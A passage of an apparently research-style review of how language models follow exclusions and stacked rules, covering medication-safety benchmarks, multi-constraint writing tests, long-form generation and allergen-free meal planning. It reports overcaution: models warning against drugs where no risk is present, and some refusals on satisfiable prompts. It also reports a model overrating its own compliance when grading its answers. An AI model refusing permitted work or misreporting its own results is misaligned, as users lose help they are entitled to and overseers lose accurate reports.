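Chen and colleagues call a mistake like the enoxaparin prescription an *oversight error*, because the model ignored something stated plainly in the record. In a *reasoning error*, the model has the observations but doesn't draw the necessary conclusion from them. GPT-5.4, for example, selected intravenous magnesium sulfate for a patient with a blood creatinine level of 2.3 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, so a level this high suggests that they are working poorly. Magnesium, which the kidneys also remove, can then build up to a dangerous level. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro selected labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure was high because of alcohol withdrawal.

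The two kinds of error probably need different fixes. If "creatinine 2.3" were copied to the end of the prompt, the model would still have to work out what the number means. A program that estimates kidney function from the creatinine level and writes "impaired kidney function" in the profile might help more. The model would then only have to notice the impairment.

The boundary between the two categories is not sharp. In Chen and colleagues' other example of an oversight error, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave concentrated dextrose, a sugar solution, to a patient with a blood glucose of 151 mg/dL, and the model had to interpret that number too. Even the enoxaparin case takes some knowledge, because the model has to know that enoxaparin is a type of heparin. The categories are also based on four published examples, so we can't tell from them which kind of error is more common.

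Other evidence also suggests that general medical knowledge is not the main limit. GPT-4o scored above 89% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, but its F1 on RxEval was 58.9. The three models with extra medical training beat their general-purpose counterparts by at most 2.2 points. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) describes a model that gave opposing judgements on the same prescription, a high dose of metformin for a patient with severe kidney impairment, even though its output included the correct warning.

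A model can also mention the deciding fact and still get the answer wrong. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on pairs of cases that differed in one detail, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function, which determined whether a safety rule applied. The models often mentioned the changed detail in their explanations but gave the same answer to both cases. On average, they answered both cases correctly in only 20% of pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%.

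The models also made overcautious mistakes. By Hou and colleagues' figures, 25 of the 28 models did worse on cases where the risk was absent than where it was present. Llama 3.1 8B, an extreme example, got 54.9% of the cases with the risk right and 10.3% of those without it. A model like this may break few exclusions simply because it warns against any drug it associates with a risk, even when that risk is absent.

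### Contraindications and interactions in simulated consultations

An allergy list names what the patient must avoid, but the model often has to work out a contraindication from the diagnosis. For example, ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of knowledge with 2,443 simulated doctor-patient conversations, of which 1,063 involved a contraindication and 1,380 involved an interaction with another drug.

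After each conversation, the model chose among three drugs. One was unrelated to the patient's symptoms, one would treat them but was unsafe for this patient, and one was effective and safe. Random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the eight models, with 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. The averages were 44.2% and 28.2%.

These scores are low, since a model that ruled out the unrelated drug and guessed between the other two would get 50%. The average on interactions was worse than random guessing, which suggests that the models tended to choose the effective but unsafe drug. However, the scores don't give the violation rate, because choosing the unrelated drug also counted as an error. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are all old now.

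Some of the errors may also be in the answers that Zhao and colleagues counted as correct. They identified safe drugs automatically, from those that their database listed for the patient's condition without the risk in question, so a missing entry could make a dangerous drug the correct answer. They kept the cases that GPT-4 scored highest, and Hou and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks marks RxSafeBench as lacking full expert validation.

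Drug interactions are harder to exclude in a long plan because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of drugs. A patient on five drugs has 10 pairs that could interact, and a patient on ten has 45. RxSafeBench places one such risk in each conversation and doesn't test how errors grow with the number of drugs.

Missing knowledge is a more likely cause here than in the allergy experiment. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, found that, for 574 drugs, Wikipedia articles and research abstracts mentioned 29% of the conditions the drugs treat but only 16% of the conditions that make them unsafe. Small language models had a similar gap. Across five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on what drugs treat rose by 18.3 points from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy on who must avoid them rose by only 5 points and stayed close to chance.

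When Rayeed and colleagues supplied a passage that stated the contraindication, the models used it as effectively as a passage about a drug's benefits. Looking up the official US drug label raised accuracy by 15.8 points on facts the label contained. Current large models can probably identify many more contraindications unaided than the small models tested.

### Prescribing without a list of options

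A list of options makes part of the task easier. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen models medical exam questions with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the choices. The size of the drop may not apply to prescribing, because these were exam questions and a model graded the answers. But in RxEval, too, the model only has to recognize a suitable drug, and each option already includes a dose and a route.

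Doses are a weak point when the model has to supply them. *GP or ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' treatment of common infections with US guidelines. ChatGPT chose the right antibiotic every time but got the dose and duration right in 75% of cases. Gemini chose the right antibiotic in 83% of cases and got the dose and duration right in 8%. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues) found that models' antibiotic doses for patients with kidney impairment varied widely and often disagreed with the references. A safe drug at the wrong dose can break an exclusion, but a test that supplies the doses can't show whether a model would make that mistake.

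Models can also leave out treatment when they write a plan freely instead of choosing from options that mention it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used specialists' ratings of 4,249 possible actions across 100 real consultation cases to grade plans that models wrote themselves. Depending on the model, the plans could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, though the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Broken exclusions therefore account for a minority of the severe errors in these plans. Reviewing medicines that a patient already takes is a different task.

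Multiple-choice questions may make models look worse at respecting exclusions than they would be in practice. Every RxEval question includes five wrong drugs chosen to look plausible. Without those options, a model might prescribe levofloxacin for the patient with pneumonia and never generate amoxicillin-clavulanate as a candidate.

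## Up to twelve rules in one short answer

A request for a week of meals usually sets rules besides the exclusion, such as a budget and a calorie target. Vasileva measured the effect of adding rules, using a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt combines one to twelve of 36 kinds of rule, all of which a program can check. Fifteen models each received 4,527 prompts.

In a sample prompt, the model must write a short essay about renewable energy under four rules. The essay must not contain the letter "e", must have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, must use no word longer than eight letters, and must include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". (The actual prompts ban less common letters than "e".) The prompts list the rules in random order and give no advice on how to follow them. The program that writes the prompts discards combinations that no text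 could satisfy, such as a banned letter that occurs in a required word. At twelve rules, it discards about 98% of the combinations it draws.

### Two pass rates

Vasileva scored the answers in the same two ways as IFEval. The *per-rule pass rate* is the share of rules followed, and the *all-rules pass rate* is the share of answers that follow every rule.

Across all fifteen models, the per-rule rate for prompts with k rules closely follows a simple formula:

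per-rule pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added rule therefore lowers the per-rule pass rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. The per-rule and all-rules pass rates are equal when there is only one rule. With eight rules, the per-rule rate is about 41% and the all-rules rate is 5.7%. With twelve, they are 29% and 1.4%.

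| Model | Per-rule rate, 1 rule | 8 rules | 12 rules | Rules at which under half of answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 42.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.9% | 40.3% | 34.3% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model by a wide margin, but even its all-rules rate dropped below 50% at seven rules. Twelve of the fifteen models dropped below 50% at three rules or fewer.

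The test's format accounts for some of the low scores. Models had to put their answer between two tags, and only 47% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses did so. In the rest, the program checked the whole response, including any reasoning the model had written out. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under that limit and second with 16,384. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since, so how the scores fall is more informative than their exact level.

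### Failures that are nearly independent

To test whether rules interfere with each other, for example whether having to count sentences makes a model more likely to use a banned word, Vasileva measured how closely failures on one rule were related to failures on another for 601 pairs of rules. The study compared answers from the same model to prompts with the same number of rules. The relation was weak, averaging 0.067 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two rules always fail together. The highest values came from rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also fails a rule that the first letters of its five sentences spell "DREAM".

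If failures are independent, a model's all-rules rate (the share of answers that follow every rule) should be roughly its per-rule rate raised to the power of the number of rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates on ManyIFEval, a benchmark that adds one to ten compatible instructions to each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval. With ten instructions, GPT-4o followed 85% of them, which predicts an all-rules rate of 20% (0.85¹⁰). The actual rate was 21%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the predicted and actual rates were both 48%.

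The calculation works only if the per-rule rates were measured with the same number of rules in place. When Harada and colleagues used the rates for each instruction on its own, their predictions for ten instructions were off by 34 points on average. As rules are added, the model follows each one a little less reliably and also has more rules to break.

The same arithmetic has to be applied to each model separately, because independence holds within a model and an average of products is not the same as the product of the averages. Applied to Vasileva's averages, it seems to fail badly. At eight rules the average per-rule rate is about 41%, and 0.41⁸ is only 0.08%, but 5.7% of eight-rule answers passed, about seventy times as many. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power gives 17% for GPT-5.5, from a rate of 80.2%, and 0.07% for Grok 4.1, from a rate of 40.3%. The average of all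 fifteen results is about 1.5%, and over nine tenths of it comes from GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

Prompts also differ in difficulty. Models almost always follow some kinds of rule and almost never follow others, so an answer's chance of success depends heavily on which eight rules are in the prompt. The filter for compatible combinations could also group easy rules in the same prompts, which would raise the average further.

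Some answers also break most of the rules at once, because the model refuses or runs out of tokens. As with the satay repeated from Monday to Friday, failures bundled this way spoil fewer answers than the same number of scattered failures would. This is probably why at least half of GPT-5.5's answers passed at six rules, when its per-rule rate of 85.8% implies that only 40% would pass if rules were broken independently.

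Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found more interference than Vasileva did. They gave three models up to twenty rules at a time, chosen at random without removing contradictions. The per-rule rate fell from about 96% with one rule to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Contradictions explain part of this drop. For example, a rule to answer in JSON, a strict data format, is incompatible with nine of the others. But by their count, about 12% of compatible pairs also failed together more often than expected (though their own 95% interval runs only from 4.6% to 11.6%). It is therefore reasonable to treat compatible rules as nearly independent, but this approximation is poor for the mix of demands a real prompt may contain.

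### A forbidden word is among the sturdiest rules

Vasileva's average conceals large differences between kinds of rule. The last column below averages over all prompts, from one rule to twelve.

| Rule | Pass rate alone | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
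| Start sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Never use the same word twice | 47% | 28% |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |

With eight or more rules in the prompt, models still avoided a forbidden word 87.4% of the time, which is 89% of their success rate when it was the only rule. Rules about the structure or order of the text lost about twice as much of their initial pass rate per added rule as rules about words and letters. Vasileva attributes this to some rules requiring continuous tracking. To write exactly six sentences, a model has to keep count and stop at the right moment, while avoiding a word only requires not writing it.

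Bans held up well in other experiments too. Anand and Chattaraj also found that compliance fell least for rules about words and most for rules about format and length. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow rules about the form of their answer while solving a second, harder task. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, but hardly at all for bans.

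Even a failure rate of 2% per answer would be unacceptable for an allergy. If a model wrote each day's menu as a separate answer and broke the exclusion in 2% of them, 13% of weeks would contain a violation. At the 12.6% failure rate seen with eight or more rules, 61% of weeks would. The 61% is probably too high, because the 12.6% rate includes answers that failed because of their format. When the program checks a model's reasoning along with its answer, a sentence such as "I must avoid the word *solar*" counts as a violation. Grok 4.1 ranked near the bottom overall but avoided the forbidden word 98.3% of the time.

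### What an allergen exclusion resembles

"No peanut" is a ban that requires no counting, like a rule that forbids one word. But it covers many words, including some that don't mention peanut, and the model has to apply it to every dish. Four other bans in these experiments help show which of these features matters.

The rule against digits and ManyIFEval's rule against commas both apply to the whole text. When each rule was given alone, models followed the digit rule 99% of the time, and GPT-4o always followed the comma rule. Models evidently have little trouble following a rule throughout a short answer if the banned thing is easy to recognize.

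A ban on a letter is much harder, and models followed it in fewer than half of answers even when it was the only rule. This is probably because models work with tokens rather than letters. The token for "garden" doesn't show the "r", so the model has to know how the word is spelled, much as it has to know what is in satay. On a scale that gives partial credit, the average score for this rule was close to 100%, although about half of the answers failed. Most of the failed answers must therefore have been almost entirely compliant, like the weekly menu with one bad dish.

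Unlike the counting rules, the ban on a letter had almost the same pass rate alone (47%) as with eight or more rules (45%). Vasileva's paper lists the ban both among the rules that degrade fastest and among those immune to load, but these figures support the second description. Among the answers that broke the ban in their actual content, 71% first did so in the opening fifth of the text, which doesn't suggest that the model gradually lost track of the rule.

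The fourth ban, on lines longer than 79 characters, comes from a companion test in which Harada and colleagues asked for short computer programs. When this was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. Adding five other rules about coding style reduced these rates to 20% and 2%. Kutomanov points out that the models may have reached a limit on how many rules they could handle, or the other rules may have made short lines harder to write.

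An allergen exclusion seems closest to the ban on a letter, because in both cases the model has to recognize the forbidden thing inside something else. Current models surely know the ingredients of common dishes better than they know spelling, so the 47% figure doesn't apply to allergens. But if the comparison is right, adding a budget and a calorie target to the request should cause fewer allergen violations than asking for dishes whose ingredients are hidden. It would also be another reason to write out each dish's ingredients, since that makes the exclusion more like a ban on a word. None of these experiments tested a ban on a meaning or an ingredient, so this is an inference.

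Additional rules can do more harm when they conflict with the exclusion. Vasileva also included 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy, to see which rule the models would break. When a required word contained the banned letter, models included the word in at least 73% of cases and respected the ban in at most 7%. But when one rule asked for numbers in digits and another banned digits, models nearly always followed the ban. A request for "traditional pad thai, no peanuts" looks more like the first case, because the requirement is concrete and implies the banned item without naming it. However, Vasileva tested each kind of contradiction with only a few prompts.

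### Scoring every application of a rule

The scores so far are for whole answers. Kutomanov scored every application of a rule separately, which is closer to checking every dish. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a meaningless stream of nouns and a list of replacements, such as "lake" to "stone", and had it copy the stream with every replacement made. In total, he scored 642,430 rule applications.

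Under the easiest conditions, with a short text and few words to replace, the model could follow 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word needed replacing, it could follow 18 or 19. These limits are based on the accuracy of individual replacements, so they can't be compared directly with the six or seven rules at which the best models failed in Vasileva's test. At 95% accuracy per replacement, an answer with 35 independent replacements would be entirely correct only 17% of the time.

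The number of rules affected accuracy less than the position in the answer did. Doubling the number of rules reduced the odds of a correct replacement by about a third. Accuracy held steady at the start of an answer, but once it began to fall, each doubling of the distance from the start cut the odds about fourteenfold. In 34% of the requests, the model also lost its place in the text or stopped early. These results come from one small, old model doing an artificial task, but they suggest that a long menu may be more likely than a long list of rules to make a model break an exclusion.

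Kutomanov also reviews two tests with far more rules than Vasileva used. In IFScale (Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 2025), models write a business report that must include up to 500 given words. At 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most errors were omissions. These rules are requirements, so the result is only weak evidence about exclusions. The other test, by Eliav, used 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one.

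It's less clear whether a rule's position in the list matters. With up to twelve rules in random order, Vasileva found no consistent effect. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, used up to twenty and found that some models followed the earliest or latest ones more reliably. GPT-4o mini followed the first eight rules about equally well, but was clearly worse at following those far down a list of a hundred. Putting the allergy first has no downside, but it probably helps little on a short list.

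### Planning, self-correction and five attempts

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. The first was asking the model to plan before writing. Control prompts allowed the same amount of output but didn't ask for a plan. For k rules, the fitted per-rule rate was 90.2% × 0.952^(k − 1) with planning and 93.0% × 0.948^(k − 1) without, and both formulas give 64% at eight rules. The larger output allowance helped one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose all-rules rate dropped below half at five rules instead of three, whether or not it planned.

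That fits what Harada and colleagues found about models that reason before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini followed all ten instructions in 53% of answers at its low reasoning setting and 78% at its high one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in 38% of answers, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. R1's reasoning went through the instructions one by one. Models that already do this may gain nothing from being told to plan, provided they have enough room to finish.

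The second remedy was self-correction, in which the model had to check and revise its own answer. This raised the all-rules pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for Claude 4.7 Opus. At best, it let a model handle one or two more rules.

Self-correction can only fix the violations that the model notices. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to prompts with ten instructions, and it judged that 65.7% followed all of them. According to the checking program, only 21.3% did. That figure matches GPT-4o's own score, so it was apparently grading its own answers. At least 44% of the answers therefore contained a violation that the model missed. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones are probably better graders, but rechecking an answer won't help if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize the violation.

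The benefits of rewriting the prompt follow a similar pattern. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganize each list of rules into a checklist, merging overlapping rules and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. With eight to twenty rules, this improved GPT-5-mini's per-rule rate by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. It made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three. A note that an allergy exclusion outranks every other rule could be useful, but the experiment didn't test that.

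Vasileva's third remedy was to generate five answers and count the prompt as passed if any one of them followed every rule. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. For the three models tested, independence would have raised the pass rate by 51 to 54 points at best, but it rose by only 22 to 24. The five answers were almost always worded differently, but a model that failed a prompt once was likely to fail it again. This doesn't contradict the finding that failures are nearly independent, which was about different rules within one answer.

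Best of five also requires a checker that can pick out the good answer. The benchmark has a program for every rule, so it can identify a good answer whenever there is one. Someone with a peanut allergy who receives five menus, only one of them safe, is no better off without a checker that can detect the peanuts in satay. With such a checker, even a single attempt is much safer, because the checker can reject an unsafe menu. The other four attempts only make it more likely that at least one menu is safe.

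## One set of instructions across hundreds of sections

Kutomanov's copying test suggested that models have more trouble with a long answer than with a long list of rules, but he used only one small model. VOLTBench, the benchmark in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, covers ten models and much longer texts. Each task is to write a document of 5 to 500 sections in a single response. The sections can be free prose, such as chapters of a novel, diary entries or the floors of a skyscraper, or structured data, such as Python functions and company profiles. Each prompt includes an instruction not to stop until every section is finished, and the researchers ran each prompt five times.

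The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and several small open models. One of the small models, LongWriter-8B, had extra training in writing long texts.

In one version of the tasks, about a fifth of the sections, chosen at random, have rules of their own. Each rule requires the first word to begin with a given letter, the text to contain a given keyword, or the content to keep to a given theme. A document of 5 sections has one such section, and a document of 500 has 100. The score is the number of these sections that comply.

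Most models followed the rules in documents of up to 50 sections. Beyond 100 sections, the number of correct sections stopped growing. In 500-section documents, 100 sections had rules, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B got fewer right at 500 sections than at 200, where only 40 had rules.

All three rules are requirements, so a section the model never writes counts as a failure. But stopping early would improve the score for an exclusion such as "no peanut", because a menu that breaks off on Tuesday can't contain peanut on Thursday.

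### Three explanations for a falling score

A model's score can fall as the text gets longer because the model stops early or skips sections. It can also fall because the model writes every section but breaks the rule at a constant rate, so more sections bring more violations. Or the model may break the rule more often in later sections.

The benchmark clearly shows models stopping early. These are the average numbers of chapters that six of them wrote when asked for an English story under simple instructions:

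| Model | 20 requested | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 50 | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 42 | 7 | 23 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 43 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| LongWriter-8B | 15 | 39 | 45 | 32 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Several models wrote less when the prompt asked for longer text. The researchers attribute early stopping to text that outgrew the context window and pushed out the prompt, but this can't explain every case, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped after fewer than 200 words. Other models skipped ahead. In one published example, a model that was supposed to write a 40-day diary wrote ten chapters of a fantasy story and then skipped to chapter 40.

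The kind of text also matters. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about three chapters when asked for 200, but it scored 99.7% when asked for 200 Python functions. The paper defines the score as correct sections divided by *required* sections, which would mean that the model wrote nearly all 200 functions correctly, although the paper's commentary describes the result as accuracy on a handful of functions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores fit the definition, since 3.0% of 100 functions and 0.6% of 500 both equal exactly three. A menu of short, similar entries is probably more like a list of functions than a novel, so the story results may exaggerate how often a model would leave a menu unfinished.

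The scores for the letter, keyword and theme rules are harder to interpret because they are totals for each document length, with no breakdown by position. The drop between 200 and 500 sections still rules out some explanations. If Qwen3-8B had written every section and broken the rules at a constant rate, it would have produced two and a half times as many correct sections at 500 as at 200. If the rate had depended only on position, the first 200 sections of the longer document would have gone as well as the whole shorter document, and the other 300 could only have added to the total.

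So the longer request must have made the model stop sooner or do worse from early on. Stopping sooner fits the story results. But the prompt for 500 sections also contained more rules, covering 100 sections instead of 40, and with five runs per prompt some of the drop could be chance. The published totals can't show whether the violation rate was constant or rising across the sections that the models did write.

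### Two models with the same plan-level rate

A better score for whole plans would not answer that question. Suppose two models always finish the menu they are asked for, and all violations are independent. One, the steady model, breaks the exclusion in 1% of dishes, regardless of their position in the menu. The other, the late model, never breaks it in the first half but does so in 1.99% of dishes in the second half.

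| | Steady model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate per dish, first half | 1% | 0% |
| Violation rate per dish, second half | 1% | 1.99% |
| Menus of 10 dishes with a violation | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Menus of 20 dishes with a violation | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Menus of 40 dishes with a violation | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Menus of 80 dishes with a violation | 55.2% | 55.2% |

The plan-level rates match at every length because two dishes from the steady model are both safe with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, the same as the probability that one late dish from the other model is safe. A menu of 20 dishes is therefore free of peanut with probability 0.99²⁰ for the steady model and an equal 0.9801¹⁰ for the late one. The average violation rate per dish is also nearly the same, at 1% for the steady model and just under 1% for the late one. Only counting violations by position distinguishes the two,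 and someone using the late model could then concentrate on checking the second half of each menu.

The late model's errors depend on how far through the menu it is, not on the number of dishes so far. If they depended on the number of dishes, its plan-level rate would climb faster than the constant-rate formula predicts, and accurate measurements at several lengths could reveal this. But real requests differ in difficulty, which makes the rate climb more slowly and could hide the effect. Rates by position are more reliable evidence in either case.

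### LongWeave and its predecessors

Earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether models could use a long input. *LongGenBench* (2024) tested long outputs by putting many questions in one prompt, having the model answer them all in a single response, and checking each answer. Yuhao Wu and colleagues gave the same name to a different benchmark, which tests whether models follow instructions when writing long structured texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists the two separately.

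*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on seven tasks, including repairing code, writing biographies from a list of facts and simulating a simple machine step by step. Each task came in four versions, with target outputs of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The best model overall, DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.9 out of 100 on the shortest version and 42.3 on the longest. GPT-4o fell from 56.2 to 25.0.

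Every model in LongWeave did worse on longer tasks. This is consistent with the paper's remark that output quality "is not directly correlated with length", because the remark compares different models, not one model's results on shorter and longer tasks. Some small open models wrote more than the reasoning models did and still scored lower, so a model that writes more isn't necessarily better.

These scores don't show why, because the researchers lengthened the tasks by adding material. A longer biography had more facts to include, and a longer program had more lines to repair. Some scores also directly penalize answers of the wrong length.

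Xiao and colleagues' analysis of failures is more informative. They had GPT-5 label the failures of one reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and checked the labels by hand. In 30.4% of failures, the model followed the easy instructions and ignored the harder ones. In 17.0%, it was still reasoning when it ran out of room for the answer, and in another 12.4% the output was the wrong length. They attributed 14.0% to "stepwise deviation", in which the model followed instructions less well as the output grew. So a rising violation rate probably contributed to the decline but wasn't the main cause.

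### Errors by position

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured accuracy at each position directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each step, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

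Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at step 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at step 100 than at step 1, so length alone had some effect. Adding errors to the history made them do worse still. Length barely affected the largest models, but errors in their history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. Models learn to continue text plausibly, and when the text is full of mistakes, a plausible continuation contains more of them.

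Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with menus. If it does, a peanut satay on Monday would make another peanut dish on Tuesday more likely, and violations would cluster late in the menu. The experiment used sums, one per turn of a conversation, and Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by errors in their history.

The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. The target for the weekly menu was stricter, at one in 35,000.

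When writing stories, models seem to contradict themselves at something closer to a constant rate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had another model, o4-mini, search them for contradictions. The number of contradictions grew roughly in line with story length. They were most common between 40% and 60% of the way through, rather than at the end.

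When a story breaks a rule it has set for its own world, the contradiction resembles a broken exclusion. On average, the rule appeared 24% of the way through the story and the violation 39%. These positions don't directly give a violation rate, because a contradiction needs an earlier statement and so can't occur at the very start. The checker may also miss more errors in some parts of a story than in others. It found only 55% of planted errors in a test, although professional writers did much worse overall.

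### Newer models write more and slip less

Early stopping is much less of a problem in newer models. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) used prompts that asked for very long texts in 20 parts. GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, compared with about 28,000 for GPT-4o mini. Their lengths also varied less, by about 4% of the average compared with 28% for GPT-4o mini. *The Position Curse* (2026) cites output limits of 128,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, more than enough for a month of detailed recipes.

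Newer models also contradict themselves less. Li and colleagues found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5 with reasoning, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's stories averaged about 1,200 words and GPT-5's about 9,000, so a count per story would have made GPT-4o look as good as GPT-5.

*LIFT* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to VOLTBench's rules for particular sections, and it varies how many rules each section has. Each step up in the number of rules lowered scores by 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. For the two larger models, the loss was nearly the same in short and long documents (1.3% and 1.7% for GPT-5.5). So having more rules elsewhere in a long document hardly affects how well these models follow the rules for the section they are writing. But these scores are averages over whole documents,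 so they don't show how well the models follow rules in the last sections.

### Forcing the model to finish

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* bases its remedy on measurements of *attention*, the weight a model gives each earlier token when computing the next one. In two small Qwen2.5 models, attention to the instructions rose sharply at the start of each new section. In one model, it fell almost to zero before the output became repetitive. In the other, it spiked abnormally just before the model skipped ahead. The researchers treat these patterns as warning signs, not proof of the cause.

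Their method, GLoBo, changes the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. It works in four steps:

1. A counter tracks the length of the current section. Until it reaches the target length, the model writes normally.
2. The program then waits for a full stop or a line break, and at that point greatly raises the score of the tokens that begin the next section's title.
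3. If no such pause comes within a set margin, for example 100 tokens, the program raises the title's score anyway.
4. Until the last section, the program blocks the token that ends the text, along with closing phrases such as "I hope these...".

When asked for 100 chapters, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 10 on its own and 88 with GLoBo, and its average output grew from 445 words to 15,651. With 500 requested, it wrote 327. Generation was about 11% slower. (The abstract gives smaller-sounding gains, a 148% increase in length and a 69% reduction in variability over "the base model". Those figures match a comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B itself, the output was 35 times as long, and its relative variability fell only from 17% to 14%.)

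Three human raters also scored the longer texts higher for following instructions, at 8.4 out of 10 instead of 5.2. But the reported gains are in length, structure and general quality, not in compliance with the letter, keyword and theme rules. Finishing the document also increases the risk of breaking an exclusion. If each dish has a 1% chance of violating a peanut exclusion, a menu that stops after 10 dishes contains peanut about 10% of the time, and one that reaches 88 dishes contains it about 59% of the time. The longer menu is more useful, but a developer who looked only at violations would think the remedy had made the model worse.

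GLoBo also requires access to the model's token scores, so it suits open models that developers run themselves.

### Writing one dish at a time

A developer can get a complete menu from any model by having a program request the dishes one by one, and can restate the exclusion in every request. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues for splitting the work this way in tasks where a model has to list every relevant item. A model that writes the whole list in one pass can't reliably detect when the list is complete, so it leaves items out even when there is no length limit. In the proposed system, a program goes through the list and the model handles one part at a time.

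Splitting the work also reduces violations if the model breaks the exclusion more often as its response gets longer. Suppose a model breaks it in 1% of the first twenty dishes it writes and 3% of later ones. A menu of forty dishes written in one response has a 56% chance of containing a violation. If the program requests each dish separately, every dish is the first in its response, and the chance drops to 33%. For a model with a steady rate of 1%, the chance is 33% either way, unless restating the rule lowers the rate for each dish.

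The evidence that restating an exclusion would prevent violations is indirect. In a study by Chen and colleagues, repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 117 of 137 unsafe prescriptions. If restating "no peanut" prevented the same share of violations, a rate of 1% per dish would fall to about 0.15%, and the share of weekly menus with peanut would fall from 30% to 5%. That would still be about fifty times the target of one menu in a thousand. Restating the exclusion would not help with a dish that the model wrongly classifies as safe.

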